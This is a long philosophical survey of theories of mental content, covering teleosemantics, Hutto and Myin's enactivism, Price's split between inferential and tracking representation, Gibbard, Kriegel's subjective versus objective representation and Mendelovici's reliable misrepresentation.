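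Hutto and Myin cite Burge in support of their criticism of teleosemantics, but Burge agrees with them only that biological function is not enough for accuracy. He thinks many animals without language have perceptions that are accurate or inaccurate.

It is less clear that constancy requires a second relation. A fuel gauge reads wrongly on a steep hill, but an engineer could add a tilt sensor to correct the error. The gauge would then give a steady reading while the float moved, which is at least similar to constancy. If the corrected gauge still only registers petrol, constancy needs a stricter definition. If it is a very simple case of perception, then perception is registration with more processing, as the layered view would suggest.

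O'Brien and Opie (2015), in *Intentionality Lite or Analog Content?*, agree that we need a kind of intentionality weaker than that of beliefs, and that it should help to explain the stronger kind. But they think intentionality without content is too weak and amounts to a return to behaviourism. They argue that the stimuli reaching an animal at any moment are too meagre to explain how varied and specific its behaviour is. Natural selection explains why there are animals that avoid predators, but not how a particular animal does so.

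The charge of behaviourism is partly unfair. Myin accepts that experience leaves lasting changes inside a bird and that these help explain its song, but he denies that they represent the song. O'Brien and Opie are right, though, that the history of a species doesn't explain how its members work.

O'Brien and Opie describe the weaker kind of content as analog, like that of a picture or a map. Brightness on an X-ray image varies with the density of bone or tissue, and this resemblance lets a doctor diagnose a cancer at a glance, although the image doesn't express a proposition. They hold that such content depends on the structure of the vehicle and its object, not on selection or learning.

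However, resemblance alone doesn't make error possible. If a fault in the machine darkens one edge of an X-ray image, the image still resembles some possible body. It is inaccurate only as an image of the patient who was X-rayed, so something besides resemblance has to connect it to her. Hutto and Myin's targeting could provide that connection for an animal's inner states. If the animal's history determines what a state is directed at, and the state's structure determines how it portrays that thing, then the state can portray it inaccurately. O'Brien and Opie could still hold that how the state portrays the thing doesn't depend on history.

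| View | What comes first | What truth or accuracy requires | What has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutto and Myin | Targeting | Social practices of making claims | Users of public symbols |
| Haugeland | Carrying information properly | Commitment to objects that behave consistently | Thinkers with that commitment |
| Burge | Sensory registration | Perceptual constancy | Many animals, with or without language |
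| O'Brien and Opie | Nothing that counts as intentionality | Structural resemblance | Any creature with analog representations |

The largest disagreement is over animals. Burge, like O'Brien and Opie, thinks that a state can be accurate without belonging to a creature that can make or defend a claim. Coelho Mollo (2015) similarly objects in *Being clear on content* that any division into contentless targeting and the contents of beliefs and desires leaves out a kind of content that is central to cognitive science but needn't belong to a belief or desire.

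Other writers think that a state can be meaningful without being true or false. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* (2024) quotes an argument from ecological psychology that information is meaningful to an animal because it offers opportunities for action, though it conveys nothing true or false. Thompson defends a related idea from phenomenology, that things appear to an animal in ways that depend on its needs and abilities. He calls this content, and objects to Hutto and Myin reserving the word for states with truth or accuracy conditions. His objection is more about what we should call content than about whether a frog's signal can be false.

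### Whether functional mappings are truth conditions

Mann and Pain accept that adding a function to a correlation is not enough for truth conditions, but they deny that this is all Millikan's theory does. To explain why, they distinguish cues from signals. The position of the Pole Star is a cue to where north is. Like a tree's rings, it can't be wrong, because nothing produces it for anyone to use. A signal, such as the bee's dance, has a sender and a receiver that selection or design has fitted to each other, and its truth condition is whatever it is supposed to match.

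They use automatic headlights as a simple case. A sensor switches the headlights on when it gets dark. If the headlights stay off in a tunnel because the sensor signalled daylight, the mismatch between the signal and the actual light level explains the failure.

This half of their reply largely succeeds. The hard problem concerns states that selection has favoured for covarying with something, whereas Millikan's theory concerns what a signal has to match for its receiver to succeed. Her theory, though based on function, also captures something like Haugeland's contrast between working properly and getting things right. If a loose wire makes the headlight sensor signal darkness just as the car enters a tunnel, the sensor isn't working properly, but the signal is correct. The reverse happened with the bees that danced for 70 metres after flying through a short tunnel. Their way of measuring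 distance worked as it had evolved to, but their dances were false.

Hutto and Myin can reply that a signal isn't *true* just because it matches what it is supposed to match. Mann and Pain ask what is missing. They point out that both sides describe the frog the same way, as having two systems that evolved together and a signal that passes between them. If the two sides disagree only over whether to call the signal true, the dispute is merely verbal. Hutto and Myin's claim that truth adds nothing to the explanation is also weaker than it looked, because on Millikan's theory a signal's truth *is* the correspondence that they already accept.

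But this success is limited, because if "true" only means that a signal matches what it is supposed to match, we still need a reason to think that a driver's belief about her petrol is true in the same sense. Millikan offers one, but the frog case doesn't establish it.

William Ramsey has argued that the features of content that seem mysterious are ordinary features of things with functions. A mousetrap, for example, is for catching mice even in a house without mice. The debate was still going on in December 2024, when Ramsey and Ian Robertson spoke at the CLEA Research Group's online session *The hard problem of content is neither* (2024).

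### Two beliefs about Mark Twain

The other half of Mann and Pain's reply concerns descriptions. In their example, Fred reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and isn't much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved local character, has died, and Fred is upset. He doesn't know that Clemens and Twain are the same man. If the content of a belief is just its truth condition, the grocer's news gave Fred a belief with the same content as one he already had.

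Followers of Frege conclude that content must also include the way a belief presents its object. Mann and Pain prefer an explanation in terms of vehicles, which they find in the work of Richard Kimberly Heck and Millikan. On this explanation, Fred has two mental structures, which Millikan calls "unicepts", that represent the same man but are connected to different things. One is linked to the name "Twain" and *Huckleberry Finn*, and the other to the name "Clemens" and the man Fred meets in the street. Only a belief that uses the second lets him infer that his neighbour is dead.

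This is a plausible account of Fred, and it shows that a theory of content doesn't need guises. The drawback is that content doesn't explain everything Fred does. It explains whether he is right, but the vehicle explains why he grieves after seeing the grocer and not after reading the paper.

The frog raises a further problem, which unicepts don't address. "Twain is dead" and "Clemens is dead" are true in exactly the same circumstances, but a moving pellet makes "There is a small dark moving thing" true and "There is a fly" false. Even someone who rejects guises therefore has to say which of the last two the frog's signal means. Mann and Pain can appeal to what the receiver needs, but then they are relying on the first half of their reply, and they have to answer rival theories on which the signal is true of the pellet.

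In the comments on Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Buckner defended Dretske against the same premise. Because Dretske's theory relies on laws, the only properties it can't separate are those that necessarily go together, such as being a rabbit and being a set of undetached rabbit parts. This didn't trouble Buckner, because he had never seen a case in cognitive science where researchers needed that distinction for a simple concept. Hutto thought that nested information was still a problem, because learning could have used a state's information that something is a bird as easily as its information that it is a robin. Buckner replied that, for Dretske, the content is only the information that isn't nested in any other information the state carries, so the state means *robin*.

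### Robots, hidden food and language

Piccinini objects first to the evidence from robots. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around apparently without using representations. Piccinini argues that even if these robots had some kind of cognition, it wouldn't follow that most of our cognition works without representations. Many animals store food in thousands of places and find it again, and our only explanation of this involves representations. Hutto replies that the robots were meant to show only that cognition without content is possible. He expects such cognition to prove widespread, but presents this as a bet on future research.

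Hutto also claimed less for the hard problem than many critics had assumed. He and Myin think that nobody can use content to rule out their alternative until someone has a satisfactory theory of content, but they don't think the problem refutes representation outright. This position is a reasonable defence of their research programme, but it gives no reason to abandon our current explanation of food-storing unless they can offer a better one.

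Piccinini's second objection is that the dispute becomes verbal if only language-like states count as representations. Cognitive scientists could call the other states "schmepresentations" and carry on as before. Hutto answered that there is a real question about whether those states have correctness conditions of any kind. He is right, but Mann and Pain think they have already answered that question.

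The third objection is that the argument proves too much. Hutto and Myin think that linguistic thought has content, so if nothing natural can produce content, they can't explain linguistic thought either. In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) accuses them of applying double standards to language and mind, and argues that a single standard would require them either to accept that basic minds represent or to deny content altogether. Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is insoluble only for people who limit themselves to covariation, structure and biological function. They also draw on anthropology, social neuroscience, and developmental and comparative psychology, and they don't try to reduce content to something simpler. This answer is consistent, but listing these sciences doesn't yet explain how content arises, and they still need to say what social life adds.

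### How social practices could produce content

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, proposed that philosophers should explain how content arose in nature. Hutto and Myin later gave an account that, as Thompson reports it, has two steps. First, people respond to and imitate one another and attend to the same things, all without representing anything. Then they develop public symbols and norms for using them. The most important practice is making claims, because people who make claims have to represent things as being a certain way regardless of what anyone says about them.

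An obvious objection is that people need contentful thoughts in order to take part in such practices. Hutto and Myin set it out as three claims that can't all be true if content has a social origin:

1. Taking part in social practices requires cognition.
2. Cognition requires intentionality.
3. Intentionality requires content.

They reject the third. Since Ur-intentionality has no content, people could have taken part in the earliest practices without it.

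This removes the contradiction, but the transition remains hard to explain. Suppose the members of a group call out when they find water, and one of them calls beside dry rocks. For the call to be a false claim, it must be wrong because there is no water, even if everybody accepts it. So the group needs a way to correct it. If a woman corrects the caller because she thinks the rocks are dry, she already has a thought with content. If she has only learned to react to calls from dry places, then the standard of truth comes from learned reactions that fit together. In that case, Hutto and Myin need to explain why the group's calls can be false when a bee's dance can't.

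They could answer that people can do more with a claim than bees can do with a dance. People can dispute it, test it in a different way or make similar claims about matters nobody will ever act on. This difference is important, but it concerns what a creature can do with a state that is true or false. It doesn't show that the bees' dances are neither true nor false, so it supports the layered view at least as well as the split view.

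In *Hard Problems of Intentionality*, Rowlands (2015) argues that Hutto and Satne provide no route from Ur-intentionality to content. Thompson similarly describes Hutto and Myin's positive story as a proposal for an account, because it includes no model of how social cognition and public symbols generate content. He also criticizes them for not using the research on culture and cognition by Lev Vygotsky, Merlin Donald and Edwin Hutchins. Hutto and Myin describe their story as a sketch in broad outline.

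Critics have also asked whether the story leaves too large a gap between people and other animals. Hutto and Myin reply that social practices introduce "kinks" into the evolution of minds but no breaks. Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word*, rejects the kinks too, arguing that practices involving content further extend action and do not differ from it in kind.

Carl Sachs, who is sympathetic to the division, worries about how its two halves work together. He recalls that Mark Lance objected to a similar view of Sachs's by comparing it to chessboxing, a sport in which players alternate between chess and boxing. If targeting and contentful thought are separate capacities, a judgement about something we see should likewise involve two activities, but we experience it as one. When a woman looks at the cup in her hand and judges that it is cracked, Hutto and Myin have to explain how the targeting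 that guides her eyes and fingers makes her judgement about that cup.

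## Separating inferential role from environmental tracking

Huw Price also divides representation in two. Hutto and Myin separate animals that respond to things from people who make claims about them, whereas Price separates two things that a single human sentence can do. "The petrol station on the moor is shut" can serve as a reason to fill up now, and if the speaker has just driven past the station, it also tracks whether the station is open. "The station is probably shut" is a reason to fill up too, and "It would be wrong to siphon petrol from the next car" is a reason not to siphon it. But it is much harder to find something in nature that these last two sentences track.

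In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, Price compares looking for the fact that makes each true statement true to a child's puzzle book, in which each sticker has to be placed on the matching shape in a picture. Finding a match is easy if philosophers can say that the fact that lying is wrong makes "Lying is wrong" true. It is difficult if they allow only the facts that natural science recognises, because some statements then have no obvious match. Some philosophers reduce these statements to scientific facts, some add facts of another kind, and some conclude that the statements are false or useful fictions. Price recommends asking instead how people came to make statements of each kind and what they do with them.

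### Two kinds of representation

In e-representation ("e" for "environmental" or "externalist"), some feature of a system does or should "vary in parallel with some feature of its environment". Price's examples are the barometer, the fuel gauge, and evolved states whose function is to covary with something, usually outside the body.

In i-representation, where the "i" stands for "internalist" or "inferential", a word or state represents because of "its position in some sort of cognitive, inferential or functional architecture". That position depends on its connections with other representations, which can be causal, computational or inferential. Price wants to define these connections without mentioning any relation to the outside world.

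These definitions classify states differently from the earlier proposals. E-representation includes states that should vary with something but don't, so it already allows for error. It also covers most of what teleosemantics says about frogs and bees. I-representation is broad too, and presumably includes the chess program's description of the board, since other routines use it to work out moves. For human claims, Price has in mind a stricter network, namely Brandom's practice of giving and asking for reasons.

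The same item can represent both by tracking the environment and by its role in inference. A driver's thought that the tank is half full varies with the amount of petrol, and she can also infer from it that she will get home. Price holds that even in this case there are two relations, neither of which is a version of the other.

### The argument from claims that track nothing

Price's argument grew out of expressivism, which explains a word's meaning by what people do with it, or by the state of mind they express with it, rather than by what it is about. A. J. Ayer held that someone who says "Stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling against stealing, much as if she had said "Boo for stealing!". Early expressivists tended to conclude that moral judgements can't be true. Allan Gibbard held this view in 1990 but gave it up when he became convinced that he understood only a deflationary notion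 of truth. On that notion, "It's true that stealing is wrong" means no more than "Stealing is wrong", so anyone who accepts the second can accept the first.

Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism takes up the task this leaves. He begins with the attitudes that moral claims express and tries to explain why people nevertheless argue about those claims and call them true or false. Price wants to extend this treatment to everything people assert. His argument runs roughly as follows:

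1. An utterance or thought is a claim if it has the right role in inference.
2. Claims about probability, morality and possibility have that role.
3. Their function is not to track a matching feature of nature.
4. So being a claim does not consist in tracking.

Few people would deny the second premise. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong too, and a speaker who accepts the first claim but rejects the second has to explain why. The first premise depends on an account like Brandom's, and someone who thinks a claim must also correspond to the world will reject it. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A philosopher who believes in moral facts that people can detect, for example, will say that moral judgements track those facts.

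Expressivism is local if it covers only some claims, such as moral ones, and global if it covers all of them. Price defends the global version but accepts that many scientific claims track things in the world. He denies that tracking is what makes them claims, or that it gives them a special kind of truth.

### What a judgement of probability does

Suppose the driver has a choice between filling up in the village, which takes ten minutes, and relying on the station on the moor. If that station is shut, she will be stranded for 200 minutes. She doesn't know whether it is open, and she has to decide before she can find out. If *p* is the probability that it is shut, relying on it costs her 200*p* minutes on average, so she should fill up in the village whenever:

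200*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.05

She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the station is shut. That gives her an expected delay of 40 minutes if she drives on, so she stops in the village. Her brother phoned the station this morning and puts the chance at 2 per cent. His expected delay is four minutes, so he would drive on.

Her judgement has a clear role in inference. It implies that there is an 80 per cent chance the station is open, and it rules out being certain either way. If her brother challenges it, she can reply that the station has been shut on one Sunday in five. It also has a practical role, because it determines how much trouble she should take to guard against a possibility she can't yet check. A creature that always knew the outcome before it had to act would have no use for such judgements. For every vocabulary, Price looks for a feature of the speakers' own situation that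 explains why they need it. Here the feature is having to act on incomplete information.

The station is either open or shut, so it has no state that her judgement of a 20 per cent chance could match. If it turns out to be shut, that doesn't show she was wrong to put the chance at 20 per cent. She and her brother had different evidence, so neither of them need have misread the station.

"There is a 20 per cent chance that the station is shut today" and "It has been shut on one Sunday in five" are different claims, even if she is tracking the frequency and would have put the chance at 50 per cent had the station been shut on half of all Sundays. She can accept the frequency and still revise her judgement when she hears that the owner is on holiday. She also needs a further step to get from a past frequency to what she should do this Sunday. Price thinks that it is easier to explain the practical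 role of such concepts if we start from that role. Philosophers who start with chances in the world have to justify something like David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, should be exactly that confident that it will happen.

The case is less clear in physics. An atom of iodine-131 has an even chance of decaying within about eight days, whatever anybody knows about it, and this looks much more like a feature of nature. Price can explain why people need a concept that guides their confidence about the atom, but that doesn't show that the concept fails to track a chance in the atom. His third premise is therefore more secure for the driver's judgement than for the physicist's.

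Even the driver's judgements may track something. Suppose that, over the years, stations she gives a 20 per cent chance of being shut are shut about one time in five, and those she gives an 80 per cent chance are shut about four times in five. Her judgements then carry information about closures, just as a monkey's calls carry information about predators. But when she gives a probability, she isn't claiming that the station is shut, and its being shut doesn't make her claim true. So her state tracks one thing while its truth-evaluable content concerns another. Such a case would refute the bold claim that a single relation explains both, unless some other tracking relation connects her judgement with what would make it true.

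### A false assertion and a false positive

Price also has to explain why philosophers treat the two kinds of representation as one. He thinks that each kind involves an external constraint, and that people mistake one constraint for the other.

Price compares the constraint on claims to winning at chess. A player can't win by deciding that she has won, but nobody could explain what winning is without describing the game. Similarly, people who give and ask for reasons hold themselves to a standard of truth that no single speaker controls. Price suggests that the practice of assertion encourages members of a community to align their commitments where that is useful. When the driver and her brother disagree about the chance that the station is shut, he mentions his phone call and she reconsiders. If they disagreed about whether liquorice tastes nice, they could leave the disagreement unresolved.

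Tracking is constrained by how a state regularly relates to its surroundings. A smoke alarm should sound when there is a fire, so it gives a false positive when burnt toast sets it off and a false negative when it stays silent during a fire.

Suppose a woman smells the toast that set off the alarm and shouts that the kitchen is on fire. Her assertion is false, and on Brandom's account she has to defend it to her neighbours or retract it, whereas the alarm only has to be reset.

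A false positive in a tracking system and a false assertion can each occur without the other. A man may jump at a garden hose because his visual system has responded to it as it does to snakes, even though he knows that it is a hose and has asserted nothing false. A schoolboy who says that 91 is prime has made a false assertion, because 91 is 7 times 13, but no detector of prime numbers has misfired.

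These examples show that the two standards differ, but not that people are confused when they connect the two in the fire case, where the alarm and the woman are both wrong because there is no fire. A defender of the single-notion view can say that the woman's claim is false for the same reason that the alarm is wrong, and that her obligations to her neighbours are additional. To answer this objection, Price needs an account of claims that do depend on tracking.

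### Sellars on picturing and truth

Price finds a precedent in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who used two notions of truth. One is generic and applies equally to empirical, mathematical and moral claims. Sellars explained it as "semantic assertibility", meaning what the rules of the language entitle a speaker to assert. The other is tied to what he called picturing, in which a sentence, considered as an object, stands in a natural relation to objects in the speaker's environment. Sellars linked picturing to the way animals represent their surroundings, and restricted it to matter-of-factual language. In 1968 he wrote that picturing "belongs in quite a different box from the concepts of denotation and truth".

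The generic notion of truth and picturing call for different kinds of research. Price would study the first by asking why creatures like us have the word "true" and what we do with it. Picturing is a relation in the world that we would have to investigate directly, and there is no reason to expect that ordinary people already have a word for it. Price thinks that "fact", "proposition" and "descriptive", like "true", have both a broad everyday use and a narrow theoretical one. In 1994 he had made a similar distinction between minimal descriptions, which include anything that can be true or false in the deflationary sense, and natural descriptions, which signal conditions in the speaker's physical environment.

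Sellars shows that a philosopher can keep the notion of picturing without using it to define truth. But he also holds that matter-of-factual language has a relation to the world that moral language lacks, which is close to what Price's local opponents want.

### Reports of red things

Observation reports are the hardest test for the split, because what someone means by "That's red" seems to depend on what reliably prompts her to say it. Michael Williams, developing Sellars's ideas, explains the meaning of such words with three kinds of rule:

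- Inferential rules connect "red" with other words, much as in Brandom's account.
- Epistemological rules concern when a speaker may make or must defend a claim. To master "red" for reporting, she needs a reliable disposition to report "x is red" only when there is a red thing in her field of vision. Her reports then generally need no justification, but in special circumstances people can challenge them.
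- A functional rule describes what the reports do, which is to express reliable reactions to something in the environment.

Brandom's parrot has something like the reliable disposition but doesn't follow the inferential rules. By contrast, a woman blind from birth can't report colours by looking, but if her brother tells her that his new car is scarlet, she can infer that it is red and not green. She can surely think that the car is red, so a thinker doesn't have to track redness by her own sight to think about it.

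Suppose two communities have colour words with exactly matching patterns of inference. In one, people say "red" when they see ripe tomatoes and "green" when they see grass. In the other, they do the reverse, and they have swapped everything else they say about the two colours to match. The words have the same place in each network of inferences, but "red" doesn't mean the same in both communities, because different things prompt people to report seeing it.

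Price can accept this. In Price's later metaphor, statements are pieces of a jigsaw puzzle that we have to solve in two stages. First we fit the pieces together, and their connections explain why they are statements at all. Then we place each cluster on a board that depicts the natural world and the speakers in it, which helps explain which statements they are. Statements about probability have to go next to the speakers' decisions, and reports of red things presumably have to go next to the speakers' reactions to red things.

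Williams insists that none of this makes tracking the same as reference. The reliable disposition is a causal relation that appears in the rule for using "red", but "red" doesn't refer to red things by virtue of that relation. Price adds that describing the disposition as reliably using "red" to denote red things would lose what is distinctive about the rule. This is reasonable, because an ingredient of an explanation needn't be identical with what it explains. The speaker is also responding to the light that reaches their eyes, as a monkey calls in response to dark shapes, so the disposition wouldn't determine by itself what the word refers to.

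Still, the test somewhat weakens Price's position. Connections between representations can explain why a report is a claim, but they can't fully explain why it is a claim about red. For reports like this one, tracking helps give the claim its content. This isn't enough to establish the single-notion view, but it suggests that the two kinds of representation are related.

### Blackburn on everyday things

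Blackburn (2013), in *Pragmatism*, thinks that a treatment like Price's should cover only some of our talk. His difficulty is with talk about everyday things such as trees. We can explain why people talk about right and wrong by describing how they live together and influence each other, without mentioning moral facts. But any explanation of why people talk about trees has to mention trees, because people see them, climb them and walk into them. This suggests that talk about trees describes the world in a way that moral talk doesn't.

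Price has two arguments against keeping this distinction. First, quasi-realists explain why moral claims look like descriptions without assuming that other claims really are descriptions. If their explanation works, it should work for claims about trees too. Second, Blackburn accepts a minimal notion of truth, so he can't say that scientific claims are true in a superior sense.

The first argument shows that a global account is available, but not that it is complete. Someone could explain how moral claims acquire their form without mentioning representation and still need it to explain talk about trees. The second argument is stronger, but it only prevents Blackburn from using the word "true" to draw his distinction. Simpson (2017) instead proposes that expressivists about ethics are distinctive because they explain ethical language and thought without appealing to representation or anything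 to which it might plausibly reduce. Minimalism about truth doesn't remove that difference.

Simpson was responding to the problem of creeping minimalism. As the conditions for counting as "true", a "fact" or a "proposition" weaken, moral claims meet all of them, and it becomes hard to say what expressivists and realists disagree about. Price regards this as mainly the realists' problem, because it takes away the notions they need to state their view, and he claims "a global victory for expressivism". The victory is smaller than it sounds, because Price agrees that tracking helps explain talk about trees but not talk about right and wrong, which gives Blackburn most of the contrast he wanted. They still disagree about whether that tracking has anything to do with reference and truth.

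### Gibbard on London and goodness

Gibbard argues that one notion of representation can explain both thinking that something is so and reliable tracking. Price had complained that the word "representation" covers two different notions, inferential role and environmental tracking. Gibbard replies that keeping track of separate objects and their visible properties fits both. When we look at the pieces on a draughtboard, our thinking corresponds to their layout, and Gibbard holds that this correspondence gives the thinking its content. He extends this pattern to science but holds that ethical thinking only resembles it.

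He supports this with an argument about translation. With a deflationary account, I can say that my word "London" denotes London, but I can't say what Pierre's word "Londres" denotes unless I also know that the two words refer to the same thing. Gibbard explains their shared reference by saying that both words track the same city, so in this case denoting something amounts to tracking it. The French "bon" also refers to the same thing as "good", but he explains this by saying that both words have the same role in expressing favour.

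Price answers that the second explanation already covers both cases. "Bon" and "good" share a rule of use, as do "Londres" and "London", so we don't need tracking to explain why either pair matches. This account is simpler, but not by as much as it seems. If the rule for "London" includes responding to London, then the two words share a rule partly because they track the same city.

Price's other main reply is more damaging. Speakers normally call something good when they approve of it, so "good" is reliably connected with approval, as "red" is with red things. If reliable tracking were enough for denoting, "good" should denote the speaker's own approval, and "That's good" would mean "I approve of that". Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had used a similar argument against expressivism. Price concludes that everyone has to distinguish the conditions under which people say something from what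 they say.

But the parallel isn't exact. If we show someone that the car she called red is orange, we have shown that what she said was false. If we show her that she doesn't really approve of something she called good, we may have shown that she was insincere or confused about herself, but not that the thing isn't good. The condition that should prompt a report of "red" also makes the report true, which isn't so for "good". This gives Gibbard a reason to connect denoting with tracking that doesn't apply to approval, though two relations can pick out the same thing without being the same relation.

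Price also thinks that Gibbard, as an expressivist, should ask only what people do when they say that a word denotes something, not what denoting is. This objection has force against Gibbard but not against Millikan, who never accepted that restriction. Price notes that identifying denoting with tracking would allow an account like hers, on which content comes before use and helps to explain it.

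His most practical reason for keeping the two apart is that nobody yet has a settled theory of tracking. The question of whether a frog's visual system tracks flies or small black objects belongs to the science of how animals track their environment. W. V. Quine's question of whether a foreigner's word "gavagai" denotes rabbits or undetached rabbit parts is about how to interpret a speaker. The two questions look alike, and someone who identifies denoting with tracking may take an answer to one as an answer to the other.

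### Whether the split applies to every claim

If probability and moral claims don't track anything that matches them, tracking can't be what makes something a claim. But tracking could still give some claims their content. Similarly, having an engine isn't what makes something a road vehicle, since bicycles are road vehicles too, but a car still moves because of its engine.

To extend his conclusion from some claims to all of them, Price needs the further principle that content has the same explanation in every claim. This principle has some support, because people use "if", "not" and "true" in the same way whether they are talking about trees, chances or duties. But that shared use supports a single account of what makes something a claim, and Price's own two-stage puzzle allows different claims to get their particular content in different ways. A defender of the single-notion view could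 therefore stop applying it to claims about duties and the chance that a station is shut, but still apply it to the claim that a tank is half full. That would be a significant concession, because the view was meant to explain truth-evaluable content in general.

Price also allows that tracking may have come first. Gibbard suggests that animals without language may do something that amounts to reasoning from "this or that" and "not this" to "that". For instance, a dog that has lost a rabbit at a fork may sniff one path, find no scent and run straight down the other. Price likes the suggestion and thinks assertion may have begun as a way for people to coordinate the states they used to track their surroundings, and may have inherited some of its general features from that role. A judgement about the chance that a station is shut would then owe its logical form to states that track things, even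 if the judgement itself doesn't have the function of tracking anything.

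## Separating what a state presents to its subject from what it tracks

Price separates tracking from a claim's role in inference, while the philosopher Uriah Kriegel separates it from how things seem to the person having the experience. When the driver looks at an apple on the passenger seat, her experience varies with the apple, which Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, calls objective representation. Her experience also presents an apple to her, which he calls subjective representation. In ordinary life, what she tracks is usually what appears to her, so he relies mostly on imaginary cases to distinguish the two.

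Kriegel defines objective and subjective representation by pointing to clear examples of each and including other states that are similar enough, rather than by giving necessary and sufficient conditions. This keeps him from building a theory into his definitions, but a reader who doubts the examples has no other way to identify the two kinds of representation.

### Four cases

Imagine a brain exactly like Kriegel's that has floated in a vat since birth. A machine stimulates it at random, and by coincidence the stimulation always matches the input his own brain gets from his senses. Whenever the machine enters a certain state, S1, the envatted brain has an experience just like the one he has when he sees an apple. On the traditional view, this experience represents an apple. Many philosophers, following Hilary Putnam, say it represents S1, because S1 regularly causes it. Kriegel thinks both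 are right, since the experience tracks S1 and presents an apple. What a state tracks can therefore vary while what it presents stays the same.

One objection is that being an apple involves a hidden biological nature, and the brain's experience couldn't distinguish an apple's nature from that of another fruit that looked the same. Kriegel concedes that the experience presents only something that looks like an apple, but he thinks the same is true of everyone's experiences of apples.

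The inverted spectrum reverses the first case. A woman whose colour experiences are all swapped sees a yellow sky on sunny days and something black and soft falling in a snowstorm. Her experiences track the same features of surfaces as other people's, but they present different colours to her.

A state can also track something without presenting it to a subject, or the reverse. Tree rings track a tree's age but don't present it to the tree. For the opposite case, Kriegel imagines a soul without a body in an otherwise empty universe. Its random experiences happen to match ours, so apples appear to it, but there is nothing for its experiences to track.

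Only the tree rings are a real case, and they don't count against a theory based on function, because showing the tree's age isn't their function. The fuel gauge is a better example for Kriegel, since it has the function of showing the petrol level but presents nothing to itself. The other cases need only be conceivable, because he uses them first to separate two *concepts*.

Kriegel moves from two concepts to two properties by considering what different observers might say about the envatted brain. One studies the wiring and says the brain's state represents S1. Another studies the brain and says it represents an apple. If both are right, Kriegel argues, they have probably identified two properties, since S1 is not an apple. This is only a presumption, because one relation can connect one thing to two others, as a woman can be the mother of two children. But a defender of a single relation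 would then have to explain how the brain's state tracks apples in a world that may not contain any.

### Kriegel's triad

Kriegel sets out three claims that are each attractive but can't all be true:

1. Subjective representation exists.
2. It doesn't reduce to objective representation.
3. Once we have explained objective representation, no other kind of mental representation is left to explain.

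Eliminativists reject the first, reductivists the second and nonreductivists the third.

An eliminativist can argue that we don't need subjective representation because tracking explains everything people do. Kriegel replies that we also want to explain how the brain in a vat comes to be in a state in which an apple appears to it, and that we can't even describe that state without mentioning what it presents.

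Robert Rupert, who defends the opposite view in the same volume, tries to explain why the description seems so natural. As Kriegel reports his argument, the inner states by which we monitor our experiences track only the presence of those experiences, not what they represent, so introspection gives us no insight into what the envatted brain represents. Kriegel answers that when we introspect, our experiences seem to be directed at things outside the mind, and that we imagine the same of the brain when we imagine being it. He is surely right about how our experiences seem, but Rupert's point was that how they seem is poor evidence of what they represent.

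Another eliminativist might accept that the brain's experience presents an apple, but deny that presenting is a kind of representing. Kriegel replies that presenting has two traditional marks of aboutness. The experience can present an apple even if there isn't one, and a similar experience can present the morning star without presenting the evening star, though both are Venus. Tracking arguably has neither mark, since a state can't track an apple that doesn't exist, and any state that tracks the morning star tracks the evening star. So an eliminativist who tries to exclude presenting by this test may exclude tracking instead.

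Reductivists accept that the brain's experience presents an apple and try to explain this by tracking. Kriegel considers three ways they might do so:

- **Tracking something inside the head.** Kriegel's brain and its duplicate both track activity in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays visual signals. But the experience presents an apple, not activity in a relay. Something has to link that activity to apples, and in the vat the link can't be tracking.
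- **Tracking that the subject can introspect.** The envatted brain doesn't track apples, so it has no tracking of apples to introspect.
- **Tracking one's own tracking.** A second inner state might track the experience as a detector of apples. Kriegel finds this more promising, but he doubts that a brain could acquire such a state without ever having had a detector of apples, which it could presumably get only from contact with apples.

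All three objections assume that an apple appears to the brain in a vat. A reductivist can avoid them by denying this, but she then has to explain why things seem different to that brain than to Kriegel's, even though it is a perfect duplicate of his.

Nonreductivists add a second source of representation, usually phenomenal character, or what it is like to have an experience. The view that some states represent because of their phenomenal character is known as phenomenal intentionality. Some of its supporters think that every other kind of representation derives from this one. Kriegel mentions two such proposals, inspired by John Searle and Brian Loar. On the first, a state that tracks something represents it only if the state could also present it to the subject. On the second, the state must have the right connections to other states that present things. Either proposal would reverse the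 layered view, since tracking would count as representation only because of its relation to experience.

Kriegel claims only that familiar tracking theories are incomplete, because they explain objective representation but not subjective representation or how the two are related. He doesn't argue that subjective representation is irreducible, and a successful reduction would fill the gap as well as an independent theory would. He also notes that when an experience is accurate in both senses, the thing it tracks is the thing it presents, and that this can hardly be an accident. A reductive theory could easily explain this match, but a theory with two unrelated sources of content would struggle to.

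### Getting colour wrong every time

Angela Mendelovici argues for a similar separation without using vats or souls. A ripe tomato reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, but some philosophers hold that our experience presents a different quality, a simple redness that nothing has. If they are right, our experience is false in the same way every time we look at a ripe tomato.

This is an example of what she calls reliable misrepresentation. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, gives three conditions for a state R to reliably misrepresent a property P:

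1. R represents P.
2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false.
3. These attributions regularly occur in the presence of some type of condition.

States like this could be very useful. Mendelovici points out that a driver can find her car by looking for something red even if nothing is really red, as long as the car looks the same colour each time. Even if sweetness and bitterness aren't in food, tasting them can still steer us towards sugar and away from poisons. She calls a case "clean" if it has the features we should expect of a reliable state: it is useful, lasts over many generations, and has a robust cause.

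Tracking theories have trouble with clean cases, in which a state is false but nothing else has gone wrong, because they fix a state's content by what it correlates with in good conditions. On a theory based on function, good conditions are those in which the state helped our ancestors. If an experience helped them find ripe fruit because it correlated with a certain way of reflecting light, then it represents that way of reflecting light, and our own experiences of ripe fruit are true. The theory allows a state to be false only if something else, such as the lighting, has also gone wrong.

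Fodor's theory has a similar problem. For the experience to represent redness, its connection with reflected light would have to depend on a connection with redness. But if nothing is red, redness never causes the experience, while reflected light still does. Fodor could say that a law with no instances connects redness with the experience, but Mendelovici thinks this makes the explanation needlessly complicated.

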